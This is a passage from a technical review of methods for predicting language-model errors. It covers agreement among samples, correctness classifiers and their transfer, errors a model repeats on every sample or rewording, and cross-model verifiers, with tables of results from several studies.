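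$$\text{AUROC}_{\max} = 1 - \frac{c\,(1-a)}{2a\,(1-c)}$$

Gemma-3-12B, for example, got 38.6% of its usable answers on GPQA right, where guessing gets 25%. The formula gives $K = 0.18$, so 53% of its correct answers were lucky and the ceiling is 0.735. Agreement had an AUROC of 0.605, which is about 45% of the way from 0.5 to the ceiling, though it looks very poor against a maximum of 1. On MMLU-Pro, which has ten options, the same model's ceiling is 0.980, and agreement's AUROC of 0.867 is 76% of the way there from 0.5.

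The ceiling assumes that the model never does worse than random guessing on any question. Partial knowledge, such as ruling out two of four options, only lowers the achievable AUROC. But suppose a model always answers half the questions correctly and, on the other half, never picks the right option and spreads its answers over the three wrong ones. Its accuracy is 0.5, so the formula gives a ceiling of 0.83, yet agreement separates successes from failures perfectly. Questions with tempting wrong options could produce a milder version of this effect. In Althoubi's data, though, all 16 results for agreement on the two multiple-choice benchmarks were at least 0.094 below the ceiling.

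The formula suggests that guessing explains only a small part of why flags predicted errors poorly on multiple-choice questions in earlier results. In the 2023 experiment, GPT-3.5 answered about 61% of the five-option CommonsenseQA questions correctly, which gives an AUROC ceiling of 0.92. The ten-layer network's two-valued flags had an AUROC of 0.63. For GPT-4.1 on GPQA in Ding's study, the ceiling is about 0.82, but the reported correlation implies an AUROC of at most 0.62. The rest of the gap must have other causes, such as wrong answers that the model repeats.

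### Moving a classifier to another model or benchmark

Labelled questions are expensive, so a classifier that works for several models would be useful. Pedapati and colleagues applied each of their classifiers to the other three models' answers on the same question set. Over the 48 transfers, AUROC was on average 0.02 lower than with a classifier trained on the target model's own answers, and the largest drop was 0.08. The transferred classifier beat the target's best untrained score in 45 of the 48 transfers. They did not report calibration after transfer or test classifiers on a different question set.

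Althoubi trained the six-signal combination on one model family's MATH-500 answers and tested it on another family's answers to the four other benchmarks. In the table, the numbers in parentheses are for a combination trained on the family it was tested on.

| Trained on | Tested on | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 | Olmo-3 | 0.837 (0.870) | 0.343 (0.097) |
| Gemma-3 | Qwen3 | 0.728 (0.843) | 0.142 (0.099) |
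| Olmo-3 | Gemma-3 | 0.813 (0.819) | 0.264 (0.148) |
| Olmo-3 | Qwen3 | 0.843 (0.843) | 0.152 (0.099) |
| Qwen3 | Gemma-3 | 0.806 (0.819) | 0.189 (0.148) |
| Qwen3 | Olmo-3 | 0.864 (0.870) | 0.097 (0.097) |

AUROC fell by 0.033 or less in five of the six transfers, so the questions were still ranked nearly as well as before. Calibration got worse in five of the six transfers. In the worst case, the probabilities were off by 34 percentage points on average, even though the ranking was still nearly as good. A rule such as "flag every answer with a failure risk above 0.3" would then flag far too many answers or far too few.

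Response length may explain part of this. The Olmo-3 models wrote 7,600 to 9,400 tokens per question on average, about ten times as many as the Gemma-3 models. A combination that has learned from Gemma to treat long responses as risky could overestimate the risk of almost every Olmo response. That would raise the predicted probabilities much more than it would change their order.

Transfer to new benchmarks is also difficult when the goal is only to estimate a model's overall accuracy. Memoli Buffa and Del Corro estimated accuracy on unseen benchmarks by averaging a classifier's probabilities. The typical error was 20 to 27 percentage points after training on one benchmark and 6 to 16 after training on four. More varied training data helped, and training on one very easy and one very hard benchmark worked better than training on two of middling difficulty. They also found almost no relationship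 between how well a classifier estimated overall accuracy and how well it flagged individual failures, because the classifier's errors on single answers cancel in an average.

A much simpler rule did at least as well as the classifier. It takes one feature, such as the highest token entropy in the response, and sets a cutoff so that the share of training responses below the cutoff matches the known accuracy on the training questions. The share of responses below the same cutoff on a new benchmark is the estimate of accuracy there. Across all training sets, the rule's median error was 8 points, compared with 13 for the classifier. The classifier matched the rule only when it was trained on the easy and hard pair.

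### Learning from a model's past record

A predictor can also take the text of the answer as input. Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, fine-tuned a language model, Qwen3-8B, on past questions, other models' responses and whether each response was correct. In the prompt, they name the model that gave the response and ask whether the response is correct. They use the probability of the token "yes" as the confidence. This method needs one response per question instead of 10 or 20, and scoring that response takes about an eighth of a second.

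Their generalized model learned from the records of eight models at once. They compared it with specific models that each learned from about 10,000 answers by a single target. On MMLU, a broad knowledge benchmark, these were the results for predicting whether Gemma-3-27B had answered correctly:

| Predictor | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Always predicting success | 0.788 | 0.50 |
| Qwen3-8B without training | 0.789 | 0.707 |
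| Specific model, trained on Gemma's record | 0.796 | 0.811 |
| Generalized model, trained on eight records | 0.836 | 0.865 |

Training on other models' records helped more than focusing on the target model's own. The generalized model also worked for Phi-3-mini, which was not among the eight. Its AUROC there was 0.876, against 0.853 for a model specific to Phi-3-mini. This is partly because many of the same questions are hard for different language models, and partly because the predictor encodes some knowledge of its own, which helps it assess whether an answer is plausible.

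Xiao and colleagues also tested whether a model is better than others at predicting its own success. They trained Llama-3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B to predict from the question alone whether the model would answer correctly. The accuracies were similar, at 77.6% and 78.2%, and they concluded that models have little special knowledge of their own correctness. But Llama answered 78.3% of MMLU questions correctly and Qwen 83.5%, so always predicting success would have been at least as accurate. The accuracies are therefore not evidence that the predictors learned anything useful, although they might still have ranked questions better than chance.

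Transfer to a new benchmark followed the pattern in Althoubi's results. The generalized model trained on MMLU ranked answers to TriviaQA as well as a specific model trained on TriviaQA, with an AUROC of 0.896 against 0.895, but its calibration error was higher, at 0.105 against 0.023. Recalibrating it with 5% of the TriviaQA data, or about 700 labelled answers, cut the error to 0.031. A user with few labelled answers may therefore do better to recalibrate an existing classifier than to train a new one.

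The main comparisons by Xiao and colleagues do not include agreement among repeated samples, so it isn't clear which method flags more failures with the same compute. The two methods should also miss different failures, because agreement cannot detect a wrong answer that the model repeats in every sample, while a predictor that has learned relevant information in training sometimes can.

### What a new classifier should beat

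Raw agreement is the most important baseline, because it uses the same sampled responses as the diversity features and needs labels only to set a threshold. Random flagging is too easy to beat. The comparison should use benchmarks that supplied no training data, where Althoubi's six signals lost their advantage, and should report a confidence interval for the difference between the two scores, as Thoria and colleagues do. The answer that the system marks must also be the one it returns. For GPT-4.1 nano on GPQA, Ding found that agreement correlated at 0.21 with whether the majority answer was right, but at only 0.12 with the accuracy of individual samples.

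Response length should be the second baseline wherever the model writes out its reasoning, especially in mathematics. If a new feature predicts errors no better than a token count, or stops helping once length is controlled for, it may only be measuring length. The rule for marking answers should not depend on length, because that would make the length baseline look better than it is.

A predictor's accuracy should be compared with that of always predicting success. If a classifier flags $n$ answers and $f$ of them are failures, it gains $f$ correct predictions over this baseline and loses $n-f$, so its accuracy is higher only if its precision is above 0.5. The ten-layer network's flags on DRAW-1K had a precision of 0.41, so it was less accurate than the baseline. Such flags can still be useful when a missed failure does more harm than a false alarm. The baseline is very hard to beat when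 the model being predicted is accurate. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, four of the six strongest models answered at least 97% of the questions correctly by majority vote, so always predicting success would be at least 97% accurate for each of those four.

A system that acts on the flags also needs to be compared with one that ignores them. According to Althoubi, Ding also used confidence to route questions among three models of different sizes. The routed system answered 36% of the questions correctly, compared with 40% when every question went to the mid-sized model.

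## Wrong answers that repeat on every sample

A classifier that uses only agreement among samples gives the same score to a wrong answer repeated on every sample as to a right one. It therefore flags either all unanimous answers or none. Unanimous answers are usually the most accurate group, so in practice it flags none and misses all the wrong ones.

Even when every sample gives the same answer, two of the 2023 features can differ slightly between questions. Gini impurity depends on how many numbers the answer contains, and centroid distance varies if the embedded text includes the model's reasoning. Neither difference is direct evidence that the answer is wrong.

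### The cap on recall

Let $u$ be the share of questions with unanimous answers, $e$ the error rate among those answers and $b$ the base rate. Unanimous wrong answers make up a share $ue$ of all questions, and failures of every kind make up a share $b$. If the classifier never flags a unanimous answer,

$$\text{recall} \le 1 - \frac{ue}{b}$$

Suppose a model fails on 200 of 1,000 questions and gives the same answer in every sample on 600, 60 of them wrongly. The other 140 failures are among the 400 questions where the samples disagree, so a classifier that flags only those questions can't exceed a recall of 140/200, or 0.70. To reach that recall, it must flag all 400, at a precision of 140/400, or 0.35. Catching the remaining 60 failures would take 600 more flags at a precision of 0.10, half the base rate.

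Repeated errors limit AUROC too. Let $f$ be the share of failures that are unanimous and $g$ the share of successes that are unanimous. At best, every other failure ranks above every success. A unanimous failure ties with the unanimous successes and ranks below all the rest, so it wins only $g/2$ of its comparisons on average. The highest possible value is therefore

$$\text{AUROC}_{\max} = (1-f) + \frac{fg}{2}$$

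In the example, $f$ is 0.30 and $g$ is 540/800, or 0.675, so even a classifier that handled every other question perfectly would have an AUROC of 0.80.

The recall formula works for any cutoff, not only for unanimity. With $u$ as the share of answers that have an agreement of at least 0.8, it reproduces the recall calculated earlier for GPT-4.1 on GPQA from Ding's data:

$$1 - \frac{0.77 \times 0.48}{0.52} = 0.29$$

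Many of GPT-4.1's high-agreement errors also persisted when the prompt changed. An average of 2.5 students tested each question, each using their own prompt. GPT-4.1 counted as confidently wrong when agreement was at least 0.8 and at most 30% of the samples were right. This happened for every student who tested the question on 28% of the GPQA questions, and for at least one student on 50%. Wrong answers to the AIME mathematics problems often varied more.

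### Errors that survive rewording

Changing the wording of a question can expose disagreement that plain resampling misses. In *Rethinking Hallucinations*, Ganesh and Shokri (2026) found over 50% inconsistency across prompts on benchmarks such as Med-HALT, a medical test. They also found that methods for detecting hallucinations detect consistency, not correctness. These methods can therefore still miss a wrong answer that the model repeats under every rewording.

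Such questions account for most errors in an experiment from *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (Zhang, Gondara and Novikova, 2026). They tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on 200 questions from each of four financial question sets. For each question, they compared the original answer with the answers to three altered versions, using ten kinds of alteration such as paraphrase, translation and reordered options. They scored consistency from 0 to 1 with an entropy-based measure.

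Of 23,170 observations, 2,014 were errors, and 1,213 of those errors had a consistency of at least 0.8. Flagging everything below 0.8 would catch the other 801 errors and raise 1,577 false alarms. Its precision would be 0.34, nearly four times the base rate of 0.087, but its recall would be only 0.40. Recall varies between the question sets:

| Question set | Errors | Errors with consistency of at least 0.8 | Recall of flagging the rest |
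|---|---|---|---|
| CFA Level 1, multiple choice | 515 | 248 | 0.52 |
| CFA Level 2, multiple choice | 542 | 317 | 0.42 |
| CMT, multiple choice | 630 | 377 | 0.40 |
| FinQA, numerical answers | 327 | 271 | 0.17 |

The low recall on FinQA is surprising, because in Ding's study wrong numbers varied more across samples than wrong letters did. FinQA questions ask for a calculation from a financial table. A model that reads the wrong row, or uses a different sign or unit from the answer key, may do so in every sample.

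Raising the threshold from 0.8 to 1.00 only reduces consistent wrong answers from 5.24% to 5.05% of observations, so flagging every question whose answers vary at all would catch only about 42% of errors. The paper's separate count of errors with an identical answer in every variant is lower, which would raise that maximum to 53%. Both estimates are less certain than 2,014 errors would suggest, because the same question appears many times with different alterations.

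### Detectors tested on repeated errors alone

An overall AUROC mixes repeated errors with scattered ones. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) separated them in *Too Consistent to Detect*. For each question, they took the model's answer at temperature zero and drew 15 more samples at temperature 0.5. They called a wrong answer a self-consistent error if all 16 responses had the same meaning according to an entailment model. One misjudged pair was enough to put a repeated error among the scattered ones, so they may have undercounted repeated errors.

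They then built two test sets for each model, one with correct answers and repeated errors, and one with correct answers and the other errors. The questions came from TriviaQA and SciQ, a set of science questions. For Llama 3.1 8B on SciQ, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.46 on repeated errors and 0.88 on the others. The table gives the range over four models and both question sets. "P(True)" is the probability that the model assigns to "true" when asked whether its own answer is true. The probe uses the model's internal activations, like the probes that Phillips and colleagues combined with entropy.

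| Method | AUROC, repeated errors | AUROC, other errors |
|---|---|---|
| Average token log-probability | 0.46–0.63 | 0.65–0.86 |
| P(True) | 0.53–0.75 | 0.67–0.85 |
| Semantic entropy, ten samples | 0.36–0.54 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Probe, trained on the other question set | 0.69–0.79 | 0.86–0.92 |
| Probe, trained on the same question set | 0.75–0.86 | 0.86–0.96 |

Semantic entropy, otherwise the best method that needs no training, does no better than chance on these errors. If every failure is unanimous, $f$ is 1 and, by the AUROC formula above, the AUROC is $g/2$, which cannot exceed 0.5. It falls below 0.5 because some correct answers scatter, and the detector ranks those as riskier than the repeated errors. The two results slightly above 0.5 probably come from sampling again, since a new set of ten responses can include a different answer even when the 16 used to define the error all agreed.

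The probe does better because it isn't limited to the pattern of answers, but it too finds repeated errors harder.

Semantic entropy's AUROC on a normal test set is roughly the average of its AUROCs on repeated and scattered errors, weighted by each kind's share of the errors. With the Llama figures, it would be 0.75 if 30% of errors were repeated and 0.63 if 60% were. The AUROC therefore depends as much on the mix of errors as on the method, and the mix seems to shift as models improve. Tan and colleagues counted both kinds of error in nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Larger models made far fewer scattered errors than smaller ones, but about as many repeated errors or slightly more.

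In the example of 1,000 questions, suppose a larger model corrects 100 of the 140 scattered errors and none of the 60 repeated ones. Its base rate falls from 0.20 to 0.10, but the cap on recall also falls, from 0.70 to 0.40. A larger model may instead correct some of the repeated errors while giving other wrong answers more consistently.

### A small model whose errors mostly scatter

Agreement between samples can work well on a weak model. In *Confidently Wrong, Silently So*, Pandey, Pandey and Raghu (2026) audited the language model of about 3 billion parameters that Apple lets developers use on its devices. The model's stated confidence averaged 98.8% on factual questions and had an AUROC of 0.47. They also trained a classifier on 15 features that a user could see in a single response, such as length, readability and hedging words, and it had an AUROC of 0.55.

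Agreement among five samples separated right from wrong free-form answers with an AUROC of 0.75 on TriviaQA and 0.79 on the school mathematics problems of GSM8K, compared with 0.51 and 0.68 for response length. When Pandey and colleagues graded the majority answer instead, the AUROCs for agreement rose to 0.77 and 0.87.

They then withheld answers when the five samples disagreed too much, with a threshold chosen on separate questions. On 103 factual questions, the share of confident wrong answers dropped from 57.3% to 4.9%. The percentages correspond to these counts:

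| | Wrong | Right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withheld | 54 | 20 | 74 |
| Answered | 5 | 24 | 29 |
| Total | 59 | 44 | 103 |

As flags for wrong answers, the withheld answers have a recall of 0.92 and a precision of 0.73, against a base rate of 0.57. Much of the drop to 4.9% comes from answering fewer questions, because withholding the same number at random would have reduced the share to 16%. Of the answers the system gave, 17% were wrong (95% interval about 8% to 35%). The method also withheld nearly half of the right answers.

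Pandey and colleagues ran a second test on 76 questions with false premises, such as questions about things that don't exist. With the wrapper, the model declined to answer or challenged the premise on 97.4% of them, and confident made-up answers fell from 75.0% to 2.6%. Part of this improvement came from general caution, since the wrapper also withheld 72% of answers to ordinary factual questions.

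The recall of 0.92 is far above the 0.29 for GPT-4.1 on GPQA and the 0.40 on financial questions. The tasks and thresholds differ, so model size can't explain the whole gap, but the contrast fits the trend that Tan and colleagues found. A small model makes many errors, and most of them vary from sample to sample.

### Do the samples influence one another?

In *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked how much agreement on a wrong answer would arise if the samples were independent draws from a fixed probability distribution over answers. For example, if a model had an 80% chance of choosing the wrong option C on a question, most of its answers would be C whether it was sampled ten times or fifty.

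They used Ding's GPT-4.1 data and new samples from five open models. A run was one set of 50 samples in Ding's data and 32 in the new data. For each run whose majority answer was wrong, they

1. estimated the model's preferences on that question from its other runs;
2. simulated new runs by drawing answers independently from those preferences;
3. kept the simulated runs whose majority answer was wrong; and
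4. divided the average agreement in those runs by the average agreement in the real ones.

A ratio of 1 means that fixed preferences and independent draws account for all the agreement. As a second comparison, they simulated runs in which the model spreads its errors evenly over the wrong options. Converting their index back into plain agreement gives these averages for GPQA runs with a wrong majority answer:

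| Model | Accuracy of single samples | Observed agreement | Simulated, fixed preferences | Simulated, errors spread evenly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.47 | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.38 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.49 | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.37 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.47 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.42 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.37 |

Wrong answers agree far more often than they would if errors were spread evenly. For the open models, the tendency to favor certain answers on individual questions explains all of the extra agreement, with ratios from 1.00 to 1.06 across both benchmarks. This is expected because separate requests with the same prompt and settings are independent draws by design.

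For the GPT-4.1 family, the ratio was 0.81 to 0.93 on GPQA and 0.59 to 0.78 on AIME. The unexplained part could be a property of these models, but the students' differing prompts are a more likely cause. If one student's prompt makes the model almost always choose C and another's makes it choose A, preferences estimated from the second student's run will understate the agreement in the first student's run. Zhang, Tang and colleagues found that letting preferences vary between runs more than accounted for the gap on AIME. They can't separate the two explanations, because every GPT-4.1 run came from the students and every open-model run came from the fixed procedure.

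The method also does not show why a model prefers an answer. A common misconception in the training data, a tempting wrong option and a faulty answer key would all look the same.

If the samples are independent, it's easy to calculate what more of them can reveal. A model that gives its favourite answer with probability $q$ on each draw gives it on all $m$ draws with probability $q^m$:

| Probability of the favourite answer | All 10 samples agree on it | All 50 samples agree on it |
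|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.005 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.61 |
| 0.999 | 0.99 | 0.95 |

Drawing 50 samples instead of ten reveals disagreement on nearly all the wrong answers in the first row but very few in the last. It also reveals disagreement, at the same rate, on right answers that were unanimous in ten samples, so the maximum recall rises but so does the number of false alarms. The classifier improves only if the model assigns higher probability to its right answers than to its wrong ones.

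In the table of GPQA results, models of similar accuracy differ widely in that preference. When the majority answer was wrong, Gemma's agreement averaged 0.93 and Qwen's 0.58. A flag for agreement below 0.8 would probably catch most of Qwen's errors and few of Gemma's.

### Switching reasoning on and off

Models that reason in writing before they answer usually also differ from other models in training, size and data, so comparing the two groups cannot isolate the effect of reasoning. Althoubi avoided this problem by comparing each of the two Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on and off, which leaves the weights learned in training unchanged. These two comparisons account for half of the study's 74,944 samples.

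Althoubi measured how often two wrong answers to the same question coincide. If $n$ samples are wrong and $n_a$ of them give the particular wrong answer $a$, the chance that two wrong samples picked at random match is

$$C = \sum_a \frac{n_a(n_a-1)}{n(n-1)}$$

If six of eight samples are wrong, four with the answer 15 and two with the answer 9, the result is (12 + 2)/30, or 0.47. The table gives the average of this result over all questions with at least two wrong samples. It also gives the share of all questions that the model got mostly wrong, meaning fewer than half of its usable samples were right.

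| Benchmark | Model | Wrong answers coincide, reasoning off | Reasoning on | Mostly wrong, reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 8B | 0.38 | 0.51 | 11% | 3% |
| MATH-500 | 32B | 0.30 | 0.49 | 12% | 3% |
| AIME | 8B | 0.14 | 0.26 | 80% | 17% |
| AIME | 32B | 0.10 | 0.19 | 79% | 14% |
| AMC | 8B | 0.22 | 0.25 | 31% | 6% |
| AMC | 32B | 0.16 | 0.59 | 31% | 5% |
| GPQA Diamond | 8B | 0.65 | 0.77 | 47% | 34% |
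| GPQA Diamond | 32B | 0.61 | 0.74 | 39% | 27% |
| MMLU-Pro | 8B | 0.60 | 0.75 | 21% | 15% |
| MMLU-Pro | 32B | 0.59 | 0.77 | 19% | 11% |

With reasoning on, wrong answers matched each other more often in all ten comparisons. The model may solve the easier problems when reasoning, so the averages could cover different questions. To control for this, Althoubi repeated the analysis on questions where the model had at least two wrong samples in both modes. The result was the same in all nine comparisons that had enough such questions.

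Most of the individual differences are uncertain, especially in mathematics, where few questions qualify once reasoning is on. Four of the ten confidence intervals include zero. The evidence is mainly that all ten differences are increases. If reasoning had no effect and the comparisons were independent, the chance of this would be about one in 1,000, but the comparisons involve only two models and the same five benchmarks. The evidence is good for these two Qwen3 models but weaker for reasoning models in general.

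Reasoning also left far fewer questions mostly wrong, 13.6% on average instead of 36.9%. A user therefore sees fewer errors in total, but those that remain are more alike. Agreement was a slightly worse detector with reasoning on:

| Model and benchmarks | AUROC, reasoning off | AUROC, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| 8B, MATH-500 | 0.952 | 0.918 |
| 8B, the other four | 0.869 | 0.805 |
| 32B, MATH-500 | 0.956 | 0.939 |
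| 32B, the other four | 0.893 | 0.830 |

The direction is less consistent on individual benchmarks, where agreement predicted errors better with reasoning off on only three of the five. Agreement remained useful even at its worst. Reasoning lowers AUROC only a little compared with how much it reduces errors, so making errors easier to detect is not a good reason to switch it off.

### Training that makes responses alike

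Developers train a model first to predict text, then to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer. *The Alignment Tax* (Mingyi Liu, 2026, not the Liu of the resampling study above) tested whether the later training makes a model's responses more alike. The questions came from TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions. For each question, Liu drew ten responses at temperature 1.0 and grouped those that shared enough pairs of adjacent characters.

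Qwen3-14B put all ten responses in one group on 28.5% of 200 questions after the further training, compared with 1.0% before it. Other models changed much less:

| Model | Before further training | After learning from example answers | After learning from preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B | 0% | 1.5% | 4.0% |
| Tulu 3 8B | 0% | 0% | 0.5% |

Liu concludes that learning from preferences causes most of the collapse and that its size depends on the training recipe. The evidence for the first claim is weaker, because Zephyr's rise from 1.5% to 4.0% is a change from three to eight questions out of 200, and Liu could not test the stages separately for Qwen, where the effect was largest.

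The rate also depends heavily on how Liu groups the responses. On all 790 questions, Qwen's rate was 40% with character overlap and 79% with embeddings. On the 200-question subset, entailment models put all the responses in one group for 6% to 9% of questions, compared with 28.5% for character overlap. Entailment models may separate long answers that make the same point with different details, and embeddings can group answers that differ in an important detail.

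The rates also move in the wrong direction when Liu changes the threshold. If two responses join a group when their overlap is at least 0.4, raising the requirement to 0.5 can only split groups, so fewer questions should have all their responses in one group. Liu instead reports an increase from 40% to 55%. This makes the percentages hard to trust, although the gap between Qwen's two versions is large enough that some real effect is likely.

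The single-group rate also depends on response length. Liu cut responses off at 40 tokens in the main experiment. On 50 questions, raising the limit to 200 tokens lowered the rate from 32% to 8%. Some of this drop comes from the measure itself, because longer texts share fewer character pairs even if their conclusions match. The abstract gives a rate of 33.5% at 200 tokens for 200 questions, possibly because of a different grouping rule.

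Semantic entropy gives the same score to all the questions with a single group, so its AUROC on them is exactly 0.50. The average entropy of the token probabilities within one response had an AUROC of 0.60 on the same questions. A model can be unsure about individual words even when all its responses give the same answer, but token entropy was a weak signal on TruthfulQA and requires token probabilities.

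### Checking with a second model

A second model can catch a repeated error if it doesn't share it. Tan and colleagues found that when Qwen2.5-14B repeated a wrong answer, Llama 3.1 70B repeated the same error on only 9.6% of those questions. They used this difference to build a cross-model probe. A verifier, which is another language model, reads the question and the first model's answer, and a small network trained on labelled answers turns the verifier's activations into an error score $s_V$. The final score combines it with the score $s_M$ from a probe of the answering model:

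$$\text{score} = (1-\lambda)\,s_M + \lambda\,s_V$$

Tan and colleagues chose the weight $\lambda$ using validation questions. Adding the verifier raised AUROC on repeated errors in all eight combinations of model and question set. The average gain was 0.06 when the probes were trained and tested on the same question set, and 0.08 when they were tested on the other one.

The verifier can also work alone, which matters for commercial models that hide their activations. For Qwen2.5-7B's repeated errors on SciQ, these were the AUROCs with different verifiers, compared with 0.825 for a probe of Qwen2.5-7B itself:

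| Verifier | Verifier alone | Combined |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.813 | 0.836 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.813 | 0.845 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.869 | 0.869 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.874 | 0.879 |

Someone who can run a large open model could therefore check a closed model's answers without access to its internals. The check takes one pass through the verifier per answer, whereas measuring agreement takes ten or more new responses. However, the verifier must first be trained on labelled answers.

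How well this works for the strongest models depends on how many errors they share. Zhang, Gondara and Novikova compared GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on 4,264 common items and found 159 on which both were consistently wrong, compared with about 45 expected if the models failed independently. Their expected count assumes error rates of about 10%, which is closer to the rate for all errors than to the rate for consistent errors, about 5%. At 5%, the expected count would be about 12, so the excess could be considerably larger than they report. However, the items include many versions of the same questions, and hard questions would produce some overlap even without a shared bias.

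Ding's smaller comparison looked at which wrong option the models chose. It covered 46 GPQA questions, and the expected shares allow for each model's general preference for certain letters:

| Compared with GPT-4.1 | Questions both got wrong | Same wrong option | Share | Expected share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15 | 10 | 0.67 | 0.31 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 14 | 10 | 0.71 | 0.38 |
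| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12 | 6 | 0.50 | 0.27 |

The overlap is much higher than the 9.6% that Tan and colleagues found, but their test was stricter because the second model had to repeat the same error on every sample. Their questions also took short free-text answers, so each had many more possible wrong answers than the three on a GPQA question. A second model is probably most useful when a question has many possible wrong answers.

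Ding suspects that some answer keys are faulty, which may explain some of the shared errors. All four models in the comparison failed on six of the 46 questions, and on one of these, the answer key lists B but every model answered D. If that key is wrong, a detector is right not to flag D, but the test counts this as a miss.
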